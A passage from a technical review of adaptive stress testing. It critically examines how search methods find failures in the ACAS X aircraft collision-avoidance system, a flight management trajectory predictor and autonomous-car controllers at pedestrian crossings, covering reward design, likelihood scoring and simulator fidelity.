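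However, the search may not have returned the most likely of these failures, because a failure of ACAS X also scores higher the further apart the aircraft stay in the simulation of the baseline system, TCAS. The average scores in the comparison with Monte Carlo sampling lie between about −2,200 and −1,400, which suggests that the testers measured distance in feet. If so, an extra 100 feet of separation under TCAS raises the score as much as a 10^43-fold increase in likelihood. The search would then favour failures where the two systems differ most clearly, and likelihood would matter only in choosing between trajectories with almost the same separation.

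### Comparing likelihoods between encounters

Lee and colleagues give a density for each example and usually also judge how rare such an encounter would be in real operation. The first three encounters in the table come from the tests of ACAS X alone, and the rest come from the comparison with TCAS.

| Encounter in which ACAS X fails | Time of failure | Density | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft cross in altitude during the pilot's delay | 36 s | 5.3 × 10^-18 | None specific to it |
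| One aircraft turns fast, the other descends fast | 48 s | 6.5 × 10^-17 | Very unlikely |
| Three aircraft receive conflicting messages | 38 s | 5.8 × 10^-7 | Very rare but important |
| Both aircraft start with high vertical rates | 40 s | 1.7 × 10^-19 | Rare |
| One aircraft turns while climbing very fast | 45 s | 2.7 × 10^-4 | Very rare |
| Aircraft turn towards each other from odd positions | 40 s | 4.3 × 10^-11 | Very rare |

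The densities do not match the testers' judgements well. The testers single out the encounter with the fast turn and descent as very unlikely, but its density is twelve times that of the crossing encounter. They also call scenarios like the one with the very fast climb very rare, although its density is about fifty trillion times that of the crossing encounter.

This is partly because the likelihood leaves out the starting state. The testers draw the starting state once and hold it fixed, and the search then multiplies the likelihoods of the commands that follow. If an aircraft starts the run in a steep climb, the climb does not lower the likelihood. The last encounter in the table is the clearest example. Lee and colleagues doubt whether aircraft could normally reach its starting positions, but the density covers only what happens afterwards.

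To compare two encounters, a tester would have to multiply each density by the likelihood of its starting state. The crossing encounter would be more likely than the one with the fast turn and descent if its starting state were more than about twelve times as likely. The published densities don't show whether it is. A tester can't make this correction for three aircraft, because the circle is a test arrangement and was not meant to describe how often aircraft meet that way.

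The encounter with the fast turn and descent also lasts twelve seconds longer than the crossing encounter. If the model draws a new turn rate for each aircraft every second, the longer encounter has 24 more turn commands. Switching from radians to degrees divides the density of each command by about 57, so the 24 extra commands shift the comparison by a factor of about 10^42, which makes a twelvefold difference meaningless.

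In 2015, Lee and colleagues described the density as a relative measure of how likely a trajectory is. That is reasonable for trajectories of equal length from the same starting state. But the later paper also compares failures of TCAS that began in different states and lasted between 40 and 50 seconds, and describes some as more likely than others under the model. The densities do not support that ranking. The study of two aircraft produced a candidate for the most likely failure from each of 18 starting states, but it does not identify the most likely of the 18.

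The experts' judgements can't be used to rank the failures by likelihood, because the testers called all 28 failures from the comparison with TCAS operationally rare. They may well be right, since a mature system should fail only in rare circumstances. A better check would be to ask pilots or controllers to rank the encounters by how readily they could occur, without showing them the densities.

### Pilots who fly against the advisory

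In some failures, the pilot first did the opposite of what ACAS X advised. For example, when advised to climb, the pilot might descend for five seconds before complying. ACAS X seemed to resolve most such cases, and a near mid-air collision usually required the pilot to accelerate hard in the wrong direction. Lee and colleagues consider this very rare because pilots do not normally fly that way.

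The disturbance model allowed this because the simulated pilot continues the intended flight during the five-second delay, and the encounter model supplies the commands as if no advisory had sounded. The likelihood penalty for a sharp descent is therefore no larger just after an instruction to climb than it would be without one. The five-second delay and the radar-based model of ordinary flying are each sensible assumptions, but together they produce a pilot who can begin a violent manoeuvre in the wrong direction while the alarm is sounding.

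The simulator does not model the effect of traffic alerts, which ACAS X issues to warn pilots about nearby aircraft well before the first advisory. Lee and colleagues therefore conclude that sudden manoeuvres before an advisory are even rarer in reality than their model predicts.

For the comparison with TCAS, the 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues added a strong penalty for pilots who accelerate heavily against an advisory, because the developers already knew about this kind of failure and wanted to see others. But the penalty lowers the ranking of such failures regardless of how likely or severe they are. A disturbance model in which the likelihood of a command depends on the advisory in force would have ranked them more appropriately. The 2020 paper gives the same results without mentioning the penalty, so its readers could mistake the absence of such failures for a strength of ACAS X.

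Pilots may also ignore advisories more often than the testers assumed. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a study of real advisories, warns that late or incorrect responses may reduce safety and reports that pilots flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly even after twelve seconds. Radar data have limitations as a measure of compliance, and failing to respond is much more ordinary than accelerating hard the wrong way. Still, the simulated pilots always complied fully after their delay, so the search could not find failures in which a pilot responded late or not at all. The disturbance model probably gave pilots too much freedom in the first five seconds and too little afterward.

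### Searches that returned no failure

The search found no near mid-air collision from 82 of the 100 starting states with two aircraft. Lee and colleagues point out that, in each case, either no failure was reachable or the search missed it. The comparison with Monte Carlo sampling suggests that the search missed some, because the tree search found failures in more encounters when given more time. A tester could learn more by extending the unsuccessful searches and checking whether new failures appear.

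Even an exhaustive search would have covered only the disturbances in the simulator. The testers list noisy surveillance among the reasons near mid-air collisions cannot be eliminated, yet the simulated sensors were perfect. Lee and colleagues note in their 2018 paper that studies using formal verification instead of simulation concentrated on core components of ACAS X and generally simplified the aircraft and pilots.

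The testers passed their results to the ACAS X team, which used them to inform development and assess the remaining risk. Lee and colleagues also say the results contributed to the case for certification, but they do not attribute any particular change in the software to the search. RTCA, the US body that sets the relevant standards, accepted ACAS X as the replacement for TCAS in September 2018.

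## A flight management system: putting severity into the reward

In the tests of ACAS X, a pass at 400 feet and a direct hit counted as the same failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues worked with engineers from GE Aviation and changed the reward so that worse failures would score higher.

### What the software computes

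A flight management system is the onboard computer that helps an airliner's crew plan and follow a route. Its *trajectory predictor* turns a flight plan into a detailed path, which another part of the system uses to command the autopilot. Moss and colleagues tested the predictor of a commercial system still in development.

The predicted path consists of straight segments and turns. Each turn is a circular arc, so its length should equal its radius times the angle it sweeps through. The testers compared the length in the predictor's output with that product and counted a run as a failure if the two differed by more than 10 feet on any turn. A failure is therefore an inconsistency in a calculation, and the test alone does not show what the aircraft would do with it. Moss's thesis, *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), lists three other definitions of failure that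 the testers considered and found inadequate: kinks where a straight segment meets a turn, gaps between consecutive segments, and sudden changes of course between consecutive segments.

Every simulated flight went from San Francisco to Los Angeles through twelve waypoints. For each waypoint, the disturbance model drew four numbers from independent Gaussians:

| Disturbance | Mean | Standard deviation |
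|---|---|---|
| Direction from the previous waypoint | 180° | 45° |
| Distance from the previous waypoint | 50 nautical miles | 30 nautical miles |
| Wind direction | −88.5° | 39.5° |
| Wind speed | 66.8 knots | 24.4 knots |

An expert set the values for the waypoints, and the values for the winds came from weather observations. (The paper prints the spreads in a covariance matrix, but their units are those of standard deviations.)

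The predictor needs the whole flight plan before it can compute a path, so the search can't use the software's response to one disturbance to choose the next. Moss and colleagues had the tree search build a plan waypoint by waypoint, using seeds as in the ACAS X tests, and run the predictor only when the plan was complete. All of the reward therefore comes at the end of the run.

### The changed reward

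Let *p* be the likelihood of the whole flight plan and its winds. A run scores

- (log p − d) × 100 if it ends in a failure
- log p − d if it does not

where the miss distance is

d = 100 × ln(10 feet ÷ largest discrepancy)

*d* is zero at a discrepancy of exactly 10 feet, positive for smaller discrepancies, and more negative as a failure gets worse, so subtracting it rewards severity. In one failure that Moss and colleagues describe, a turn continues about 3 nautical miles past its intended end. That is about 18,200 feet, or 1,820 times the threshold. The natural logarithm of 1,820 is 7.51, so *d* is about −751.

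Without the factor of 100 in *d*, this overshoot would add only 7.5 points to a score in which log p runs into the hundreds. The testers chose 100 to match the expected range of the log-likelihood, so that likelihood would not dominate the reward.

The reward overcorrects by giving severity too much weight. It multiplies the logarithm of the discrepancy by 100, so it ranks failing runs by p × (discrepancy)^100, where p is the probability of the flight plan. Doubling the discrepancy adds 69 points, as much as making the flight plan 10^30 times as likely. This is equivalent to setting λ to 0.01 in the weighted sums discussed earlier.

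The range of the log-likelihood was a poor guide because most of the log-likelihood is a constant. With the standard deviations above and with angles in degrees, distances in nautical miles and speeds in knots, a plan with every disturbance at its mean has a log-likelihood of about −213, and an ordinary random plan has one of about −237. But ordinary plans differ from one another by only about 5 points, and a 5% change in the discrepancy changes the reward by the same amount. The search therefore favors a slightly larger error even when it makes the plan much less likely, so it's closer to a search for the worst failure than for the most likely one.

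### When a failure scores worse than no failure

The other factor of 100, which multiplies the whole score of a failing run, is meant as a bonus, but it works only if log p − d is positive. Since log p is negative here, the failure has to be severe enough for −d to outweigh it. Otherwise, the multiplier makes a negative score a hundred times worse.

Take flight plans of ordinary likelihood, with log p at −237:

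| Largest discrepancy | Outcome | d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inches | No failure | 407 | −644 |
| 9 feet | No failure | 11 | −248 |
| 11 feet | Failure | −10 | −22,747 |
| 50 feet | Failure | −161 | −7,606 |
| 100 feet | Failure | −230 | −674 |
| 3 nautical miles | Failure | −751 | 51,380 |

A typical random flight plan produced a discrepancy of about two inches. Such a plan scores higher than every failure with a discrepancy of up to about 100 feet, and failures that only just exceed the threshold score worst. The gap widens for less likely plans. At a log-likelihood of −600, a failure needs a discrepancy of about 4,000 feet to score above zero.

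A mild failure also steers the search away from similar runs. Tree search rates a branch by the average score of the runs that pass through it. If nine runs along a branch score −644 and a tenth finds an 11-foot discrepancy, the average drops to about −2,850, and the search will favor branches where it has found nothing wrong. Engineers would usually look more closely near the discrepancy, since a small error can be the first sign of a large one.

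The cutoff also depends on the units. Measuring the two angles in radians instead of degrees raises the log-likelihood of every twelve-waypoint plan by 97. An ordinary plan then needs a discrepancy of only about 40 feet, instead of 107, to score above zero. With an additive bonus, a change of units cannot reorder runs of equal length, but it can when only the failing runs are multiplied.

Adding a constant would have been safer. If every failing run scored log p − d + 1,000, all failures with a log-likelihood above about −1,210 would outrank all safe runs, and the order among the failures would stay the same. Moss and colleagues warn that their reward may not suit other problems. In their own experiment, the discrepancies the search found were mostly enormous, so the flaw probably did little to stop it from finding severe failures, though it may well have hidden mild ones.

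### The cross-entropy method

The testers compared their search with plain Monte Carlo sampling and with the *cross-entropy method*. *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, by Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, describes this method as an adaptive form of importance sampling. Importance sampling draws disturbances from a *proposal distribution*, under which failures are more common than under the disturbance model. It then weights each run by how likely its disturbances are under the disturbance model relative to the proposal, so that the estimates still hold for normal operation. Importance sampling can need fewer runs than plain sampling, which, according to the same paper, needs ten billion runs to estimate a probability of one in a million with a relative error of 1%.

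A good proposal is hard to guess, so the cross-entropy method learns one:

1. Draw a batch of disturbances from the current proposal and run the simulations.
2. Keep the *elite* runs, those that came closest to failure.
3. Fit a new proposal to the elite runs. For a Gaussian, this means taking their mean and covariance.
4. Repeat with the new proposal.

Moss explains that the first batches must be large and varied enough to include something near the important failures, or the method can settle around the best of a poor set of runs. His thesis develops variants that train a low-compute statistical model on all the runs so far, but the flight software comparison uses the original method.

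For that comparison, the testers started the proposal with waypoints an average of 1 nautical mile apart, with a standard deviation of 3, instead of the disturbance model's 50 and 30. They evidently suspected that closely spaced waypoints would cause trouble, and they built this suspicion into the starting point of the cross-entropy method but not into the other methods.

### More failures, but hardly worse ones

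Each method ran the predictor 5,000 times. As a further baseline, the testers drew 5,000 published routes from a navigation database that the developers already used for testing. The discrepancies in the last column are calculated from the reported values of *d*.

| Method | Failures | First failure at run | Lowest d | Largest discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 | −1,147.9 | 159 nautical miles |
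| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 | −1,077.3 | 79 nautical miles |
| Monte Carlo sampling | 5 | 128 | −1,127.7 | 130 nautical miles |
| Navigation database | 0 | None | 411.0 | 2 inches |

Adaptive stress testing produced almost 900 times as many failures as plain sampling, but its worst discrepancy was only 22% larger. Plain sampling found just five failures, the worst of which was a discrepancy of 130 nautical miles. Moss and colleagues' conclusion that their search finds more severe failures holds for its average run, but a tester who wanted one example of a terrible prediction would have done nearly as well with random flight plans.

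Adaptive stress testing found its first failure soonest, but this is weak evidence that it searches better. At five failures in 5,000 runs, plain sampling would need about 1,000 runs on average to find one, so it was lucky to find its first at run 128. Moss and colleagues also observe that their tree search behaves much like random sampling at first and starts to exploit the failures it has found only after about 500 runs.

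The cross-entropy method did poorly despite its hint. Its average run had a discrepancy of about a quarter of an inch, which was further from failure than the average random plan. Moss and colleagues report that it got stuck in a local minimum.

One in a thousand random plans failed in this simulation, which the testers take as a sign that failures may be common in the environment they built. The 88% failure rate of adaptive stress testing mainly reflects how persistently the method repeated what had already produced failures.

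### Were the failures more likely?

Moss and colleagues also report that their search found failures about ten times as likely as those from plain sampling. Their measure, as printed, is a ratio of average log-likelihoods:

log(p of the method's failures) ÷ log(p of the Monte Carlo failures)

The reported values are 13.1 for adaptive stress testing and 4.5 × 10^-161 for the cross-entropy method. Values above one indicate higher likelihood.

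The formula can't have produced these values. Since the logarithms are negative, a ratio above one would mean that the method's failures were *less* likely. The values are also the wrong size, because Moss plots the failures' log-likelihoods on a scale from −700 to −200, and the ratio of any two numbers in that range is between 0.29 and 3.5.

The values make sense as ratios of the likelihoods themselves. The natural logarithm of 13.1 is 2.6, and that of 4.5 × 10^-161 is −369. If the Monte Carlo failures had log-likelihoods near −237, those from adaptive stress testing would average about −234 and those from the cross-entropy method about −606. Both values are within the plot's range.

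On this reading, the cross-entropy failures were far less likely. But adaptive stress testing's advantage over plain sampling is only 2.6 points, on a scale where ordinary flight plans vary by about 5. The Monte Carlo average comes from five failures, so chance could easily move it by 2 points. A shift of about a twentieth of a point in each of the 48 random numbers is enough to produce the whole advantage, which amounts to a factor of 13 in likelihood. The experiment doesn't establish that adaptive stress testing found more likely failures than plain sampling, and there was little reason to expect it to with a reward that weights severity so heavily.

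### Thousands of failures, perhaps a few faults

The 4,394 failures were very similar in severity. If the safe runs resembled the average Monte Carlo run, the reported mean of *d* over all 5,000 runs implies that the failing runs averaged about −1,107, which corresponds to a discrepancy of 106 nautical miles. The reported standard deviation implies that they varied little around that average. The 3-mile overshoot that Moss and colleagues illustrate was much milder.

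Moss and colleagues acknowledge that some failures differ only in minor ways, because the search exploits failures it has already found. Two of their settings encourage this. Halfway through the random part of each run, the search reuses the best choice it has found so far, which they credit with finding failures sooner. The bonus for trying neglected choices also can't exceed about 30 points with their settings, whereas a failure with a discrepancy of 106 nautical miles scores about 87,000. The search does keep adding new seeds, but once it has found such a failure, nothing in the reward favors finding a different kind. A later section discusses rewards that do.

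Two identical waypoints in a row triggered many of the failures. Moss adds that duplicates do not always cause a failure and that the neighbouring waypoints also matter. In some failures that only adaptive stress testing found, the waypoints were close together but not identical. In the 3-mile overshoot, they were 486 feet apart.

These near-duplicates are arguably the study's most useful result. An engineer who had seen only the identical waypoints might add a check that deletes repeats, but the predictor would still fail on two waypoints 486 feet apart.

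It remains unclear how plausible such a flight plan is, and the likelihood penalty doesn't help much in judging it. Under the disturbance model, a distance near zero has a quarter of the density of the average distance of 50 nautical miles, so placing two waypoints almost on top of each other adds a penalty of only 1.4 points. About 5% of the distances the model draws are even negative. The expert's Gaussian gives a reasonable spread of distances for a typical route, but it wasn't built to estimate how often a real plan contains two waypoints within 500 feet of each other.

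The navigation database is better evidence on that point. None of the 5,000 runs on its routes failed or came within 9 feet of the threshold. Even so, the true failure rate on such routes could be as high as about 6 in 10,000. Crews can also enter waypoints by hand, and a slip could create a near-duplicate that no published route contains. To judge how plausible these failures are, a tester would need records of the plans that crews enter.

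The severity scale has a similar gap, because a larger discrepancy scores higher but is not necessarily more dangerous. The direct distance from San Francisco to Los Angeles is about 290 nautical miles, so a crew would probably notice a turn whose length was wrong by 106 nautical miles. An error of a few hundred feet could pass unnoticed, and the reward steers the search away from errors of that size. Moss and colleagues say that assessing the effect on flight operations would require running each failure through the full flight management system, including the aircraft's dynamics and guidance. In his thesis, Moss says the next step in validation is to assess the risk of the failures found.

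The testers gave the predictor's engineers a set of failures as input files they could replay. *POMDPStressTesting.jl* (Moss, 2021), which describes the software behind the study, reports that the method remained in use during development, alongside the tests that certification requires. Including severity in the reward is optional in that software. By default, every failure earns the same bonus, however severe it is (POMDPStressTesting.jl, *Library/Interface*).

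## A car at a pedestrian crossing: blame, repetition and failures the search never reaches

The flight software could fail only through its own error, but at a pedestrian crossing the search also controls a person, who can cause a collision by walking into the car.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) sets up the crossing that several later studies reuse. A car approaches at 25 miles per hour (11.2 metres per second) on an empty two-lane road while a pedestrian walks across. The controller is a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance. It treats the closest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle to stop behind and ignores anyone still on the pavement. Koren and colleagues concede that this makes the car unsafe, but they wanted to test the search rather than build a good driver.

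At each step the search sets six numbers for every pedestrian: her acceleration along and across the road, and the errors in the car's measurements of her position and velocity in both directions. The disturbance model is a Gaussian centred on zero, so on average she walks straight on and the sensors are exact. The model does not depend on where the car is, so she is as likely to speed up in front of an approaching car as on an empty road.

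Every collision receives a reward of zero. A safe run loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end. Each earlier step loses log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance of that step's disturbances from their mean. The logarithm favours single large disturbances even more than the unsquared distance discussed earlier. One 6-sigma disturbance lowers the reward by 1.9 points and ten of 0.6 sigma lower it by 4.7, although the disturbance model makes the ten small ones far more likely.

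Koren and colleagues tested two search methods from three starting positions. The methods were tree search and *deep reinforcement learning*, which stores its policy in a neural network. In the first position, the pedestrian starts roughly at the kerb, and both methods made her turn and walk towards the car until they collided. In the second, she starts two metres further back. The car does not react to her until she steps into the road, when it has very little time to respond, so she only has to keep walking for them to collide. The best run lost 1.7 points in total, less than a run drawn at random from the disturbance model would lose in two steps. The third position adds a second pedestrian from the other side, who walks into the car much as the pedestrian does in the first.

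Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for the first and third collisions and the car for the second. An engineer can learn what to repair only from the second, which shows that the car should monitor the pavement as well as the road. This collision was also by far the most likely, since the best runs from the pedestrian's other two starting positions lost 62 and 52 points. But the search found it only because someone had put the pedestrian in the right place beforehand.

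Deep reinforcement learning found a more likely collision than tree search did from all three positions. The paper also says it needed less than 1% of the simulation steps, which overstates its advantage. The paper multiplied the average number of steps in one tree search by 100, to account for repeating the search to gain confidence in the result. A single tree search from the second position needed about 18,500 steps to find a collision, while deep reinforcement learning needed 800,000. From the other two positions, a single tree search needed 6 and 16 times as many steps as deep reinforcement learning.

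### Collisions that the car could not have avoided

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes two faults in searches of this kind. They tend to return collisions that the car could not have avoided, and to return the same collision repeatedly.

For the first fault they used *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of formal driving rules by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua. If everyone follows the rules, no collisions happen, so a collision means that somebody broke a rule. The rules define a safe distance ahead and a safe distance to the side. Corso and colleagues set braking at 0.7 times gravity and assumed no reaction delay, so a car travelling at 11.2 metres per second needs 9.1 metres ahead of it to stop for someone crossing.

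Danger begins when the pedestrian is within both distances, and what the car must do depends on which limit was crossed last. If she was already close to the car's path when it came within 9.1 metres of her, the car must brake hard. If the car was already within 9.1 metres when she approached its path, it only has to avoid moving sideways towards her.

The new reward counts a collision as a failure only if the car behaved improperly for more than a chosen share of the run. All other collisions get the large penalty for safe runs. (As printed, the formula also deducts more from a non-failing run the more improperly the car drove, which would steer the search towards good driving. The text describes the opposite aim, so this is probably a misprint.)

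Corso and colleagues trained one policy with each reward at a crossing with a single pedestrian and drew 1,000 runs from each policy. The car was blameless in most of the collisions found with the original reward. With the RSS reward, it had driven improperly in all of them, and in most cases for over a quarter of the run. In an example from the original search, the pedestrian walks into the side of the passing car. In the example from the RSS search, sensor errors keep the car from stopping at all when she walks out in front of it.

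The second example is more useful to an engineer and probably more harmful, because a car that doesn't brake hits the pedestrian at full speed. But Corso and colleagues do not report how likely either kind of collision was, and their search could add only positive errors to the measurements, up to one unit per step. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the more useful collisions needed a much worse sensor than the others.

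The verdict also depends on the settings. A tester who allows the car slower reactions excuses more of its collisions. Suppose the pedestrian approaches the car's path when the car is 12 metres away and travelling at full speed. With no reaction delay, the car still has room to stop, so it must brake. With a delay of half a second, the safe distance grows to 15.6 metres. The car is already closer than that, so the collision counts as the pedestrian's fault.

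Even with no delay, the car may not be at fault under the rules in some collisions that Koren and colleagues blamed on it. A driver who sees someone striding towards the kerb would slow down early. The rules require nothing of the car until the pedestrian is close to its path, and if the car is within 9.1 metres by then, they never require it to brake. If a child runs out eight metres ahead and is killed, the RSS reward does not count the collision as a failure. That may be the right choice for a team looking for bugs, but such a collision is severe and not especially rare, and software that slowed the car beside a crowded pavement might prevent it.

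### The same collision twenty-five times

To discourage repetition, Corso and colleagues added a bonus for collisions that differ from those already found. They measure the difference between two collisions by dividing each path into the same number of segments and averaging the distances between the centres of matching segments. The bonus for a new failure is this average distance, taken over the best failures so far and multiplied by a constant γ.

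They tested the bonus with two cars, one behind the other, and a pedestrian on each side of the road. A failure meant that the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the rear car. Each tree search ran for the same number of iterations and returned its 25 best failures.

| Cause of the failure | Original reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Lead car brakes too little near a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
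| Pedestrian moves too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

In a typical run with the original reward, the lead car stopped well short of the crossing and a pedestrian then walked up to the car. The distance term in the reward probably encouraged this, because it scores a safe run higher the closer the pedestrian finishes to the car.

The bonus added ten failures that may point to faults in the driving software, although the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25. Distance between paths is a crude measure of how much failures differ. An engineer learns the same thing whether a pedestrian walks into the car from the left or the right, even though the two paths are very different. Collisions with nearly identical paths can also have separate causes, such as a sensor error in one and late braking in the other.

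The constant γ also sets the trade-off between novelty and plausibility. This reward deducts the Mahalanobis distance itself at each step. With γ at 10, a path that lies an average of two metres from the earlier ones gains 20 points, which offsets four extra 5-sigma disturbances. Corso and colleagues do not say what value they used or how likely the ten new failures were.

Du and Driggs-Campbell (2019), in *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing*, also used tree search at a crossing. They report that the search found more diverse and more relevant failures when they added knowledge of driving to the reward. Both had worked on the earlier study, so the result is not independent confirmation.

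### Before the first collision, ordinary behaviour scores best

Both remedies change how failures rank against one another, so they don't help a search that hasn't found one yet. At that stage, the likelihood penalty can hinder the search.

Suppose a safe run loses 100,000 points and the reward has no distance term. In one run, a pedestrian starts six metres from the middle of the car's lane, walks normally and crosses safely, so the run scores −100,000. In another, she hurries, the sensors misjudge her, and the car misses her by ten centimetres. If the penalties for these disturbances total 150, the run scores −100,150. The second run came much closer to the failure the tester wants to find, but its lower score pushes the agent towards more ordinary runs. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that a mature system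 fails only after a series of unlikely disturbances. The penalty therefore pulls the search away from failures more strongly as the system improves.

A distance term can counteract this pull, but a tester may have no good measure of how close a run came to failure. Koren and Kochenderfer therefore tried *Go-Explore*, an algorithm that had set records on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must complete several tasks before scoring any points. Go-Explore keeps a pool of moments from earlier runs. Each new run replays the disturbances that led to one of those moments and continues at random from there, so it doesn't need luck to repeat an unusual beginning. The algorithm returns more often to moments it has seldom visited and to those with a high estimated reward. It draws new disturbances uniformly, which makes extreme ones as common as mild ones.

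They compared it with the two older methods on three versions of the crossing.

| Version | Distance term | Steps | Deep reinforcement learning | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 50 | Found the likeliest collision | Found a collision | Found the least likely collision |
| Medium | No | 50 | Found none | Found the likeliest collision | Found a collision |
| Hard | No | 100 | Found none | Found none | Found a collision |

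The medium version removes the distance term and also moves the pedestrian two metres further back, so the experiment does not show which change stopped deep reinforcement learning from finding a collision. The medium and hard versions have the same car, pedestrian and five seconds of simulated time, and differ only in step length, which is a tenth of a second in the medium version and a twentieth in the hard one. Tree search found a collision in the medium version but none in the hard one. A tester who had used only tree search on the hard version might have reported the car as safer because of a simulator setting.

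Go-Explore reaches collisions but does little to make them likely. Koren and Kochenderfer therefore added a second phase, which trains a neural network to improve on a collision from the first phase. This second phase raised the likelihood of the best collision for every method that had found one. In the easy version, where a collision happens if the pedestrian just behaves normally, it brought tree search and deep reinforcement learning close to the perfect score of zero. But it used batches ten times as large, so some of the gain may come from extra simulation.

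### Collisions between the chosen starting points

A search that keeps one starting position can also miss failures that begin elsewhere. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) varied five starting conditions: the pedestrian's position in two directions, her speed, and the car's position and speed. They split each range in half, giving 32 regions, and ran three kinds of search from the centre of each region. They also trained a single policy on starting conditions drawn from the whole space.

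| Search | Regions with a collision | Score of the likeliest collision |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, from the centres | 21 | −145.8 |
| Older neural network, from the centres | 29 | −139.4 |
| Newer neural network, from the centres | 30 | −125.5 |
| Single policy, from the same centres | 25 | −98.9 |
| Single policy, from anywhere in each region | 32 | −91.7 |

The most likely collision did not start at any of the 32 centres. A finer grid would help, but the number of searches grows quickly, and three values for each condition already require 243. The single policy avoids running a separate search for each centre, but it also misses some collisions. It found a collision at 25 of the centres, while a network trained separately for each centre found one at 30, so the single policy missed a collision at at least five centres. Tree search missed one at at least nine.

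As in the aircraft tests, the scores leave out how likely each starting condition is. The study drew them uniformly, so a pedestrian who starts at rest counts as much as one who starts at walking pace. The later *Dynasto* (2026) also searches over starting conditions, using an evolutionary algorithm for these and reinforcement learning for the behaviour of other road users.

### Letting people mark the dangerous moments

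A tester can drop the likelihood penalty instead of correcting for its effect. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, did this for a car on a simulated three-lane motorway. The search chose one of five actions for each of the eight nearest vehicles: change lanes left or right, accelerate, brake, or carry on. This gave 390,625 combinations per step, and the drivers react to one another, so nobody had a trustworthy disturbance model.

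People labelled moments from simulated runs as dangerous or not, and a neural network learned to predict their labels. At each step, the search received a reward based on how dangerous the network rated the situation. When the network's prediction was uncertain, the reward depended more on the distance to the vehicle ahead.

Du and Driggs-Campbell also tried to identify critical moments by how much better the controller estimated its best action to be than its average one. This worked little better than using distance alone. A car boxed in at a safe distance has only one good action, so the moment is classed as critical even though nothing is wrong. Just before an unavoidable crash, every action is equally bad, so the moment is not classed as critical.

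The human labels did better than the distance reward. From one of two starting configurations, the median share of steps in which the car broke the RSS rules was 32% with the human labels, up from 21% with the distance reward. Results from the other configuration shifted in the same direction.

This comes closer to searching for severity than anything at the crossing, but it measures how long the danger lasts rather than how much harm the crash does. A run gains reward with every dangerous step, so a slow build-up to a minor bump can outscore a sudden crash at high speed. Without the likelihood penalty, the reward no longer discourages the eight drivers from acting together in ways that real traffic never would.

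### Carrying a failure into a detailed simulator

The simulators in most of these studies are simple, so a collision may be caused by the simplification rather than by the car. A detailed simulator with realistic sensors would show which, but it is usually too slow for the many runs that reinforcement learning needs. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for failures in the simple simulator first and then transfer them to the detailed one with the *backward algorithm*, which is also the second phase of the Go-Explore study.

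The algorithm takes a complete failing run as its example. It starts the detailed simulation ten steps before the end of that run and trains the agent to cause a failure from there. When the agent succeeds, the algorithm moves the start four steps back and trains it again, until the agent can cause the failure from the beginning. Each new stage is easy because the agent has already learned to cause a failure from the previous starting point. If five starting points in a row produce no failure, the algorithm rejects the example as a product of the less detailed simulator.

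Koren and colleagues measured computation in simulation steps. In the fourth column of the table, the agent starts from the policy it learned in the simulator that needs less computation.

| What the cheap simulator simplifies | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, backward algorithm | The same, starting from the cheap policy | Cheap steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, in steps five times as long | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
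| Numbers, rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| Filtering of sensor noise, switched off | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
| Perception, with no simulated laser scanner | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible | 100,000 |

The method reduces the number of detailed steps by between 56% and 95% without the low-fidelity policy, and by up to 94% with it in the three cases that allow it. Whether it saves computation overall depends on how much computation a low-fidelity step takes. In the case with the filter switched off, the method replaces about 42,000 detailed steps with 112,000 low-fidelity ones, which saves computation only if a low-fidelity step takes less than about three-eighths as much as a detailed one.

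Koren and colleagues also ran the crossing in DriveSim, an industrial simulator from the chip maker NVIDIA, and found a collision after 4,060 detailed steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, the 265,450 less detailed steps that came first would have taken about 27 days in DriveSim. The car still used the simple driving formula, so the test is better evidence about the method than about industrial driving software.

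In all four comparisons, the collisions found by the backward algorithm were also somewhat more likely than those found by a direct search. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that starting from failures found in a simpler simulator may make it harder to find some that only the detailed simulator can produce. They consider this a serious flaw when estimating the total failure probability, but a much smaller concern when looking for one instructive example.

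Missing the failures that a low-fidelity simulator can't produce matters more to a tester who is looking for severe ones. In the truck tests described earlier, the severe collisions took larger perception errors than the mild ones, and perception is the first thing a low-fidelity simulator leaves out. A collision that begins with glare on a camera cannot occur in a simulator without cameras, so the backward algorithm will never receive it as an example. Starting from the policy trained in the low-fidelity simulator can narrow the search further. Koren and colleagues saw several cases in which an agent that started from that policy found no failure but an agent trained from scratch did.

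### Ranking candidates in a learned model

*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reserves the slow simulator for promising cases, but it replaces the fast simulator with a learned one. It tests controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a process that leaves a log of every practice run. It uses this log to train a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what the controller will do next and what will happen as a result.

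The tester supplies a starting configuration, such as a car-park layout or the shape of a road. DreamTest uses a world model to imagine several runs from it and combines their predicted failures into a score. A search uses the scores to propose 50 configurations, and the simulator then runs each one. Only failures in the simulator count, so an error in the world model may waste a test without creating a false failure.

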